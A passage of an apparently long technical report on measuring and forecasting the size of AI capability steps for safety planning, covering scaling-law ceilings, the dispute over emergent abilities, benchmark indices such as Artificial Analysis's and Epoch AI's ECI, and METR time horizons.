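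The number of attempts also changed the shape of the curve. With one attempt per problem, the fitted pass rate levels off as compute increases, but with about a hundred attempts this plateau disappears.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, come closest to measuring a ceiling directly. Using scores on six benchmarks for about 7,000 models, they estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models with a given amount of pre-training compute fall below. At 10^24 FLOP, that score was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems. They fitted the ceiling to older models and checked whether newer ones stayed under it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share that did was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. More new models than expected exceeded the ceiling on the hard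 mathematics problems and, to a lesser extent, on following instructions. Post-training also improves these two skills the most, whereas models that have only been pre-trained already come close to the ceiling on tests of knowledge.

Taking compute into account improved the predictions less than one might expect. The average error in the share of newer models under the ceiling was 2.2% when the ceiling depended on compute, and 3.6% when it was the same score for every model. Zhang and colleagues compared the ceilings only over the range of compute that the older and newer models shared. They found that a ceiling can hold from one generation to the next at the same compute, but a developer about to train its largest model yet needs a ceiling that holds beyond that range.

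### The dispute over sudden abilities

An error of a few points in a forecast is tolerable, but a new ability that appears without warning is much worse. Ganguli and colleagues gave some well-known early examples. Among the versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, all those with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion was right 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. In a family of Google models that write computer programs, the share of correct programs rose from 6% to 13% when the model size doubled, after hardly changing over the previous hundredfold increase in size. Researchers call such jumps emergent abilities.

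In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mainly from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that a model produces each digit of an answer correctly with probability p, that the answer has L digits, and that the test gives credit only when every digit is right. If the digits are independent, the score is p^L. Steady improvement in p then produces a score that stays near zero for a long time and rises steeply later. The same arithmetic applies to any task in which every stage has to succeed:

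| Success at each stage | Success on a 5-stage task | Success on a 20-stage task |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, the jumps in its scores disappeared. In BIG-Bench, a large test collection, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Schaeffer and colleagues also blamed test sets too small to distinguish a low score from zero, and the small number of large models. For example, Ganguli and colleagues had no GPT-3 result between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. If both models saw the same amount of text, that gap was almost two fourfold steps in training compute, and testing at every fourfold increase would have produced a result in between.

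Several later papers disagree. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models on two broad knowledge exams as they trained. Scores began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain level, even with continuous measures in place of right-or-wrong marking. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that some tasks, such as modular arithmetic, still show a jump after the scoring rule is changed. It also objects to the formula for detecting jumps, which would not count scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models as emergent, though most people would call the last result a jump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, but this evidence from small models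 may not apply to dangerous abilities in large ones.

Changing the scoring rule does not remove the danger, because an attack on a computer system usually works or fails as a whole. Heim and Koessler make the same point about getting a mathematical answer exactly right. If Schaeffer and colleagues are correct, a developer can get a warning by measuring success at each stage, since a rise from 80% to 90% is visible long before a 20-stage attack becomes reliable. If ability instead stays flat until the loss passes a threshold, the success rate at each stage also stays flat and gives no warning. For a safety plan, the most important unresolved question in the dispute is which of these is true.

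### From benchmark scores to dangerous abilities

The evidence is thinnest for the link between general benchmark scores and the ability to cause a particular harm. Heim and Koessler judged forecasts of model capabilities highly unreliable, citing the wide disagreement among forecasters. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) still listed better predictors of capabilities that could lead to loss of control as future work. (METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

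Training compute can fail to predict the capability of biological models. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data. Hooker points out that one such model, xTrimoPGLM, used about six times that much without appearing to pose a clearly different risk from its predecessors. The threshold probably did not apply to Galactica, a general science model with some ability to work with biological sequences, because biology was not its main training material.

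Developers also have to know which ability to forecast, because they can't extrapolate scores on a test that nobody has thought of. Ganguli and colleagues describe a fantasy game built on GPT-3 whose players found that, with the right inputs, they could get the game to discuss any subject.

### What ten times the compute buys

Some researchers have tried to convert compute into something more meaningful than a score. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model should complete with a given success rate, usually 50%. Whitfill and colleagues, one of whom works at METR, assumed that the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, A × C, and that A improves through compute spent on experiments. Both time horizons and compute grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, this implies a power law:

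log Y = constant + γ (log A + log C)

The exponent γ, which relates time horizon to effective compute, is estimated at about 0.454 from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models whose members differ mainly in training compute. At that value, ten times the effective compute multiplies the time horizon by 10^0.454, or about 2.8, and four times the effective compute multiplies it by about 1.9.

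Under these assumptions, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons. With OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, a model that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The theory leaves out the possibility that AI systems speed up research without more compute. Including human researchers in the theory changes little, as halving compute growth still cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45%. The shape of the curve matters more. The data flatten somewhat at the top, and if the curve does too, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

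The conversion does not fit recent history well. According to the essay *METR Time Horizons*, time horizons grew about 3.3-fold a year on the older trend and about tenfold a year for models released in 2024 and 2025, while compute costs rose no faster than before. With γ at 0.454, 3.3-fold growth needs effective compute to grow about 14-fold a year. If training compute grew fourfold, efficiency grew about 3.5-fold, in line with common estimates. Tenfold growth needs effective compute to grow about 160-fold a year, which means 40-fold efficiency growth if training compute again grew fourfold. Methods may have improved that quickly, but it seems more likely that the γ measured on Llama and Qwen does not carry over to models trained heavily with reinforcement learning. Under either explanation, a developer that had used the older relationship as a ceiling would have set it too low.

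### GPT-5 and Claude Mythos Preview

GPT-5 is the clearest case of inputs and outcomes moving in opposite directions. OpenAI released it in August 2025, about five months after GPT-4.5. It took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so a limit on the growth of raw compute would not have applied to it. Yet its index score implies a 28-fold step in effective compute, which means efficiency must have grown by more than 28-fold. A developer using Epoch AI's best guess for the usual rate of efficiency growth, tenfold a year, would have expected a gain of about 2.6-fold over five months.

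Heim and Koessler expected post-training to improve gradually, and thought it unlikely to let models "leapfrog" others with orders of magnitude more compute. A 28-fold gain, about 1.4 orders of magnitude, fits that expectation poorly. The comparison exaggerates the step a little, because OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model, between the two models, and a developer that had fully tested o3 would have measured the step from o3. GPT-5's score also comes from its high reasoning setting, which uses much more computation per answer.

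Computation at the time of use is also an input, but it comes after training. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its standard setting and at a much higher one. The higher setting improved the same model's position relative to the general trend by 7.8 percentage points. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the legal thresholds it reviewed puts obligations on computation at the time of use. It still recommends training compute as a first screen for potentially powerful models.

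Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, is harder to interpret. Anthropic scores its models, including unreleased ones, on an index that combines many benchmarks, and the scores had been rising by 15.7 points a year. Anthropic estimated that the rate from Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, was 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times as fast. Two months at that rate equal about 8.6 months at the old one. If the faster trend starts one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, the rate is only 1.86 times as fast. On Anthropic's graph, Opus 4.6 appears to score about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161, a gain equal to roughly six months at the old rate.

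Anthropic measured its slopes, but a trend with so few models at the end of it is fragile. The figure of more than eight months comes from an outside calculation using the steeper slope and release dates, which may not match the dates when the models were ready. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, speculated from Anthropic's total supply of chips that Mythos Preview took around 10^27 FLOP, which is close to the long-run trend for the largest models. If the guess is right, a forecast based on compute would have missed much of the jump. But leaked information suggests that Mythos Preview belongs to a new, larger class of model than Opus, so the increase over Opus 4.6 may have been large even if the total was on trend. Without a compute figure for Opus 4.6, outsiders cannot calculate the step in inputs.

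Anthropic credits the gain to human research and has kept the details secret. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, returned to the earlier trend.

### Testing during the run

A developer with an unreliable forecast can still test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Suppose the last fully tested model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the new run will take 3.2 × 10^26, which is two fourfold steps, over 90 days at a steady speed. The run passes the old model's compute on day 6 and reaches four times that amount on day 23. The final fourfold increase takes up the remaining three-quarters of the run, so the developer has more than two months to test the day-23 checkpoint and can stop training if the results are worse than expected.

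Checkpoints also improve the forecast, because they come from the actual model and method. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) fits a curve to stand-in measurements that take little compute at early checkpoints, then extends it to later ones. In pre-training, the forecasts extended to about four times the compute, which is one full step. In post-training, they extended to nearly twice the compute, with an average error of about 4% of the measurement's range.

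This approach can reveal that a method helps more at full scale than it did in small trials, or that an ability has appeared earlier than forecast. It can also mislead, because a large model partway through training has seen too little text for its size and is probably weaker than a smaller model trained efficiently with the same compute. An ability that depends on the loss falling below a threshold may appear only after the last checkpoint. A thief could also steal the checkpoint while the tests are running.

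Gains from post-training are the hardest to detect. A checkpoint from pre-training does not include them unless the developer post-trains it too, which takes time and can only approximate the final process. The developer could also take checkpoints during post-training, but could not space them by compute. Training the checking model that Davidson and colleagues studied added almost nothing to the FLOP count, so a schedule that tests at every fourfold increase in FLOP would have included no tests during that work.

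## Benchmark averages and latent-ability indices

A developer that tests a checkpoint or a finished model gets a score for each benchmark. To say how large the scaling step was, it has to combine these scores into a single number. The simplest way is to average them. The alternative is a latent-ability index, which uses a statistical model to estimate the single underlying ability, not directly observed, that would best explain all the scores. The two methods can give different answers about which of two steps was larger.

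### How an average measures a step

Suppose the last fully tested model scored 40% on a hard benchmark and 70% on an easy one, and the new model scores 50% and 80%. The average rises from 55% to 65%, a step of ten points. Anyone can check this calculation, but it requires running every model on every benchmark. If nobody had run the old model on the hard benchmark, its average would be 70%, and the new model would appear to be five points worse.

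Saturation is a bigger problem. A test no longer distinguishes between models once their scores are close to 100%. Ho and colleagues write in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. For example, o1 and its stronger successor o3 would probably both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading. The same happens at the bottom of the scale. GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI models, would both score 0% on the very hard problems of FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much better.

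A saturated test keeps its full weight in the average, but its score can barely rise. If half the tests are saturated, a 20-point gain on the others raises the average by only 10 points. As more tests saturate, steps look smaller even if models improve at a constant pace, so a developer limited to a 10-point rise per step could take larger and larger steps without exceeding the limit. Whoever maintains the average eventually has to replace the saturated tests with harder ones, which lowers every model's average although no model has changed.

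### Artificial Analysis's index

Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, publishes a prominent benchmark average called the Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

| Category | Test | Material | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 91 tasks from long business projects | 15% |
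| | AutomationBench-AA | 657 tasks across simulated business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | 100 tasks based on long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 tasks on a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 scientific tasks on the command line | 15% |
| | CritPt (hard subset) | 40 problems with exact answers | 10% |
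| General | AA-Omniscience | 3,000 factual questions | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 questions on reasoning and knowledge | 10% |

The weights are a judgment about what matters, and they have large effects on the index. Solving one more CritPt problem on every attempt adds a quarter of a point, while one more correct answer in AA-Omniscience adds about 0.003 points.

The scoring rules also affect how much a gain in ability raises the scores. GDP.pdf has about 13 criteria per task and gives credit only when all of them are met. Raising the pass rate on each criterion from 90% to 95% would therefore double the score, from about 25% to 51%. AA-Briefcase uses an Elo rating, the system best known from chess, based largely on AI judges' comparisons of pairs of submissions. Artificial Analysis converts the rating to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a gain of 100 Elo points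 raises the test score by five percentage points and the index by 0.75 points.

Some of the index measures carefulness more than skill. A third of the weight of AA-Omniscience rewards a model for not making up answers, and a model that breaks a safety rule in an AutomationBench task gets no credit for that task. A new model could therefore gain several points by being more cautious. Customers benefit from that caution, but the higher score gives a developer little evidence about whether the model has become better at causing harm.

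On October 28, 2026, Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had scored nine points above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. Its *Articles* list shows that it had published its assessment of Argon only four weeks earlier. If Argon was the last model Google had fully tested, the scaling step was nine points. With the weights in the table, a model could gain nine points on the index by improving nine points on every test, 36 points on the two coding tests only, or 60 points on a single test with a 15% weight. These models would be very different from a safety point of view.

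The category scores help distinguish these cases. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which has a total score of 26.0. It scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 31.7 in the general category, 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science.

### When the tests change

Replacing an index's tests can change the order of models as well as their scores. On version 3 of the index, according to the news site AIgazine, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 73 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70. Version 4 replaced it in January 2026, and the news site The Decoder reported new scores of 48 for Gemini and 49 for Claude.

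Several smaller revisions followed in 2026:

- In June, Artificial Analysis upgraded three tests, removed one and gave more weight to agentic work, in which a model uses tools to complete a long task.
- In August, Artificial Analysis replaced the AI models that grade some of the answers. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.
- In September, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, because models had saturated it. It added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, and explained that it had held back updates for some time to keep the index stable through several major launches.

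A developer that compared its new model's score with one recorded last spring would therefore measure the change in the tests as well as the change in the model. To calculate the step, it first has to rerun the last fully tested model on the new version of the tests.

In early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored four points above GPT-5.6 Sol on version 4.2 of the Artificial Analysis index. Google's nine-point step in October was not necessarily more than twice as large, because Artificial Analysis moved to version 5 that autumn and the two figures may come from different tests. Even on identical tests, a four-point gap between one pair of models can reflect a larger gain in ability than a nine-point gap between another pair, depending on how hard the tests are for each pair.

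### Separating ability from difficulty

Teachers have a similar problem when students take different exams. Item response theory (IRT) deals with it by estimating students' ability and questions' difficulty together. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* lists its main assumptions: a more able person is always more likely to answer correctly, one dominant ability explains the answers, the answers are otherwise independent of one another, and a question's difficulty is the same whichever group answers it.

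Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but treats a whole benchmark as if it were one question. The formula is

score(m,b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

- score(m,b) is the score that model m should get on benchmark b, between 0 and 1.
- C_m is the capability of the model.
- D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark, on the same scale as capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
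- α_b is the slope of the benchmark, which sets how quickly the score rises as capability passes the difficulty.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). It turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 and traces an S-shaped curve.

Suppose an easy test has difficulty 0 and a hard test has difficulty 5, both with a slope of 1. A model with a capability of 1 scores σ(1) = 73% on the easy test and σ(−4) = 1.8% on the hard one. A model with a capability of 2 scores 88% and 4.7%. The average of the two scores rises by nine percentage points when capability rises by one unit. The table continues the series.

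| Capability | Easy test | Hard test | Average | Gain in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.8% | 37.5% | |
| 2 | 88% | 4.7% | 46.4% | 9.0 points |
| 3 | 95% | 12% | 53.6% | 7.2 points |
| 4 | 98% | 27% | 62.5% | 9.0 points |
| 5 | 99% | 50% | 74.7% | 12.1 points |
| 6 | 99.8% | 73% | 86.4% | 11.8 points |
| 7 | 99.9% | 88% | 94.0% | 7.6 points |
| 8 | 99.97% | 95% | 97.6% | 3.6 points |

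Capability rises by one unit in each row, but the gain in the average ranges from 3.6 to 12.1 points. The gain is smallest when both tests are nearly saturated. It also dips between capabilities 2 and 3, where the easy test is mostly saturated and the hard one is still too hard. The gain also depends on which tests are averaged. If the developer replaced the easy test with one of difficulty 8, the average for a model with a capability of 5 would drop from 74.7% to 27.4%, and the next unit of capability would add 15.1 points instead of 11.8.

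A benchmark's slope also affects how much its score changes for a given gain in ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises 20 points on WeirdML, from 39% to 59%, and 47 points on ARC-AGI, from 25% to 72%.

Real scores show the same pattern. The table below gives scores from an early version of Epoch AI's ECI, along with results on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and on the much harder FrontierMath.

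| Model | ECI | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.1 | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 136.3 | 38% | 6% |
| o3 (high setting) | 144.3 | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 (medium setting) | 150.0 | 87% | 25% |

From GPT-4.1 to o3, the competition score rose by 46 points and the FrontierMath score by 4. From o3 to GPT-5, the competition score rose by only 3 points, but the FrontierMath score rose by 15. A developer that relied on the competition alone would have thought at that point progress had almost stopped.

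IRT also shows how much each test contributes to the estimate of a model's ability. Columbia Public Health gives the information from a question as α² × p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. This peaks at p = 50% and falls to about a twenty-fifth of the peak at 99%. A nearly saturated test therefore has little influence on the estimate, though it would keep its full weight in an average.

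### Comparing models that took different tests

The statistical model estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only scores. This is possible only because some AI models have scores on several of the same tests.

Suppose that both slopes are 1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 0. Model P takes only the easy test and scores 73%, so its capability is 1. Model Q scores 88% on the easy test, so its capability is 2. Q also scores 4.7% on the hard test. The formula gives that score when a test's difficulty is three units above the model's capability, so the hard test has a difficulty of 5. Model R takes only the hard test and scores 12%, which puts its capability two units below the test's difficulty, at 3. R is therefore two units more capable than P, although they never took the same test.

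This result depends entirely on Q. If Q had by chance scored 2% on the hard test, the difficulty would come out as 5.9 and R's capability as 3.9. An error of less than three percentage points in Q's score would have changed the estimate of R's capability by almost one unit. Errors matter most near 0% and 100%, where the curve is flat, and matter less when many models link the same tests.

In practice, the slopes are unknown too. Ho and colleagues start with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjust them all to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. For 179 models and 38 benchmarks, they estimate 255 unknowns (179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes) from 1,324 scores.

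Two of those unknowns have to be set by hand, because the scores cannot determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves each difference C − D unchanged, and doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the zero point and unit by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

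Standard IRT uses answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues used whole-benchmark scores because more detailed results are unavailable for many benchmarks, and this let them cover a much longer period. A drawback is that the result depends on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would make its questions count about twice as much.

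### The ECI in practice

The public index grew out of this work and, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, now uses 41 benchmarks. The early version that supplied the mathematics scores above had 1,123 scores for 147 models and 39 benchmarks. A complete table would have had 5,733 entries, so about four in five were missing. Almost the same proportion was missing from the data of Ho and colleagues, in which the average model had scores on about seven of the 38 benchmarks.

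Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects other scores from public leaderboards and developers' own reports. It acknowledges that developers may report only their best results, and relies on the other two sources to reduce this bias. Different testers also use different prompts and software. Artificial Analysis avoids much of this by running its tests under standard conditions, but it covers fewer tests.

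Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. On the scale Ho and colleagues used, the same two models scored 1.81 and 2.65, so one of their units is worth about 24 ECI points. As with Celsius, the zero is arbitrary, so these scores do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI intends a ten-point gap to represent the same difference in capability anywhere on the scale, but whether it does is disputed.

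Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds models or scores, which can change the results for old models. It describes these shifts as slight, but a scaling step is also a small difference. In the early version, o3 scored 144.3, 5.7 points behind GPT-5. A later Epoch AI table gives o3 a score of 147.1, only 2.9 points behind GPT-5's fixed 150. The gap had roughly halved, though neither model had changed. A developer that used the ECI to set a limit would have to recalculate both models' scores in one fit, and might find that a step it had already approved was larger than it thought.

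A change in how Epoch AI handles settings probably explains part of the difference. It used to score each setting of a model separately. In the early version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with it, a gap of 4.4 points. In early 2026, according to AIgazine, Epoch AI began to use each model's strongest result across all settings. That suits safety planning, which depends on knowing the most a model can do. It also slightly favors models that testers have run in many settings, because some of the best results will be due to luck.

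Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It scales them to match the general index, so a model with a mathematics score of 160 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160, even if its own general score is 155. To get a score in a domain, a model needs results between 5% and 95% on at least two of the domain's benchmarks. The cybersecurity index includes many tests that the general index leaves out, so it comes closer to measuring a capability that a safety plan might limit.

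### Uncertainty and the 2026 change of method

A three-point step means little if either score could be off by three points. Ho and colleagues estimated the uncertainty roughly, by moving one model's capability away from its best-fit value until the error of the fit had grown by 5% and using the distance moved as the error bar. They also repeated the fit 100 times, leaving out a random selection of benchmarks each time. The yearly gain of the best models, 0.55 units in the full data, stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95% of the trials. The trend is therefore fairly insensitive to the choice of benchmarks, although the estimates for individual models are less certain.

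Epoch AI's later tables give a 90% interval for each model's score. o1, released in December 2024, scores 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7), and o3, released four months later, scores 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5). The step is 4.4 points and the intervals do not overlap, so o3 is clearly ahead of o1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released two weeks before o3, scores 144.6, and its interval reaches up to 147.3. That overlaps with o3's interval, so it is hard to judge from the two intervals whether the difference between these models is real.

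In November 2026, Epoch AI replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian model. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, which summarizes Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry's report on the change, the new model gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Least squares finds the single set of values that fits best. The Bayesian method starts with very broad assumptions about the possible values and works out how plausible each combination is given the scores. It produces a sample of plausible answers, usually 4,000, each containing a capability for every model and a difficulty and slope for every benchmark. A model's ECI is now the average of its capability values across the sample, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those values.

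This helps measure steps because the developer can subtract one model's score from another's within each of the 4,000 answers. If the new model were more than five points ahead in 3,600 of them, the probability that the step exceeded five points would be 90%. Two separate intervals cannot give this figure, because errors in two models' scores are often related. For example, if the fit overestimates the difficulty of a test that both models took, it will tend to overestimate both models' capabilities, and much of the error will cancel in the difference.

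The new method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so noisier benchmarks have less influence. It assumes that noise is greatest in the middle of the score range, so if a benchmark's scores typically vary by ten percentage points around an expected 50%, they should vary by six points around an expected 90%.

Epoch AI also made its entry rule stricter. A model used to need four benchmark results, and now at least four must fall between 10% and 90% after Epoch AI normalizes the scores. A model with ten results of 98% would not qualify, because such high scores give little information about how far its ability exceeds the tests' difficulty.

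The two models that define the scale have fixed scores, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, so their scores have no uncertainty. The real distance between them is still uncertain, but that uncertainty affects the size of the unit and appears in other models' intervals. If the distance could be 10% larger or smaller, a model 20 points above GPT-5 would be uncertain by about two points for this reason alone. The effect grows with distance from the two reference models, so it is greatest for the newest and strongest models.

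### What a planner can learn before training

Before a model is trained, an index can at most provide a trend to extrapolate. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning. If the last fully tested model scored 155 and the next one is due in six months, the faster trend predicts 162 and the slower one 158. Neither forecast changes if the developer plans to increase its compute tenfold rather than double it.

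The relationship Ho and colleagues estimated between training compute and index score gives an expected step size for a developer's plan. If methods stay the same, quadrupling compute adds 0.168 × ln 4 = 0.23 units, or about 5.5 ECI points. Better methods add about 0.3 units a year at fixed compute, or about 3.5 ECI points in six months. A developer that quadruples its compute and trains six months later should therefore expect a step of about nine points.

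The separate parts of this forecast are more uncertain than the total. The gain from a fourfold increase in compute alone ranges from 4.0 to 6.6 points across the three LLaMA families. But the less compute helps in a family, the more of the past gain must come from better methods, so the totals range from about 8.7 to 9.7 points. The pace at which methods improve has a wide margin of error, which could easily move the forecast by another two points in either direction.

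Extrapolation also assumes that the next model will resemble the previous ones. Ho and colleagues tested this by using the trend up to September 2024 to forecast the following year. They deliberately chose that date as a hard case. The forecast was slightly too low because reasoning models arrived, and errors in that direction matter most for safety.

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how quickly their method could detect a sudden speed-up in progress. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months if all models sped up. However, it also raised an alarm 38% of the time on average when the pace had not changed. On real data, it placed a change in about April 2024, when the yearly gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units. This was a 1.95-fold increase, just under their twofold threshold for an alarm.

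### What it can learn after training

Once the model exists, the developer can run a selection of benchmarks and place it on the scale. Epoch AI has published its code, and a developer can include unreleased models, as Anthropic does with its own version of the index. The developer can then measure the step in points and convert it into months of typical progress. At the typical rate of 14 points a year, the 4.4 points from o1 to o3 amount to a little under four months. The models came out four months apart, so the step was normal by this measure.

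The size of the step also depends on which earlier model it is measured from. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 is about a year of progress ahead of GPT-4.5, which was already behind o1 when it was released, but only 0.14 units, or about three months, ahead of o3.

The developer can also convert the index back into expected scores on particular tests, which may mean more to a safety team, and compare these with the actual scores. A model that does much better than expected on hacking tests, for example, has gained more in that area than its index suggests.

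The newest models are the hardest to measure. By the time a model leads the field, it has saturated many of the older tests, and the remaining ones are so hard that few other models have scored well on them. Ho and colleagues think that their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests, because most of the available scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. The fit may then overestimate the capability of a new model that does well on them, until later models provide enough results to correct it. A developer deciding whether to build on the new model cannot wait for those results, but can reduce the error by running several older models on the same hard tests, including the last fully tested one, and by adding tests on which that model and the new one both score far from 0% and 100%.

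## Time-horizon doublings

An ECI point has no meaning outside the index, but METR's time horizon is measured in a familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs to do a task. It is usually measured at a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. If the last fully tested model had a time horizon of two hours and the new model's is four hours, the scaling step is one doubling.

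### How METR measures a time horizon

METR began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which software can mark automatically. Picking out a shell script from four file names takes a person about three seconds. Converting data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run much faster takes eight hours. The measurement has four stages:

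1. Skilled professionals do each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average does. If METR has no usable times for a task, a researcher or outside expert estimates its length. The original timings took more than 2,500 hours of work.
2. The model attempts each task six to eight times, using software that lets it run commands and see the results. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at roughly the human level.
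3. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time.
4. METR finds the human times at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The formula for the curve is

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

- p is the probability that the model completes the task.
- t is the time that people need for the task.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, p is 50%.
- β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
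- σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI formula.

The ECI formula has the same form, with capability in place of ln h and difficulty in place of ln t. The main difference is that Epoch AI infers a test's difficulty from models' scores, while METR bases a task's difficulty on how long the task takes humans.

The 80% horizon works out as h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 719 minutes, or about 12 hours. Its 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6. With those values, the curve predicts the following success rates:

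| Time a person needs | Predicted success of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 1 hour | 81% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

The longest tasks in the set take people about 30 hours. Even there, the curve for Opus 4.6 has fallen only to 37%, so METR has very few tasks that are clearly too hard for the model.

### What the figure does not mean

In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 12-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long it can work alone. When AI models succeed at a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people. A long task here means work such as debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could divide them up.

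A model's chance of success also varies widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's original tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. If repeated attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts at a task would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Giving a model more attempts therefore helps less than the 50% figure suggests.

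The curve also doesn't show how the risk of failure changes as a model works through a task. Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, which would give it a half-life. A model with a two-hour horizon would then succeed on 71% of one-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. Ord later concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that the curve cannot settle the question, because it compares different tasks. If half the tasks are easy for a model and half are hard, the model soon fails most of the hard ones. Most of the remaining tasks are then easy, so the average risk falls even if the risk within each task never changes. A developer that wants to know how long it can leave a new model unsupervised would have to run the same tasks repeatedly and record when the failures happen.

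The human time for a task also depends on who does it. METR's professionals start each task without background knowledge, like a new employee or a freelancer. On a small set of METR's own software problems, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the software. The same model would have a much shorter time horizon if it were measured in the maintainers' time.

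### The step between two models

The size of a step in doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the two time horizons:

step = log₂(h_new / h_old)

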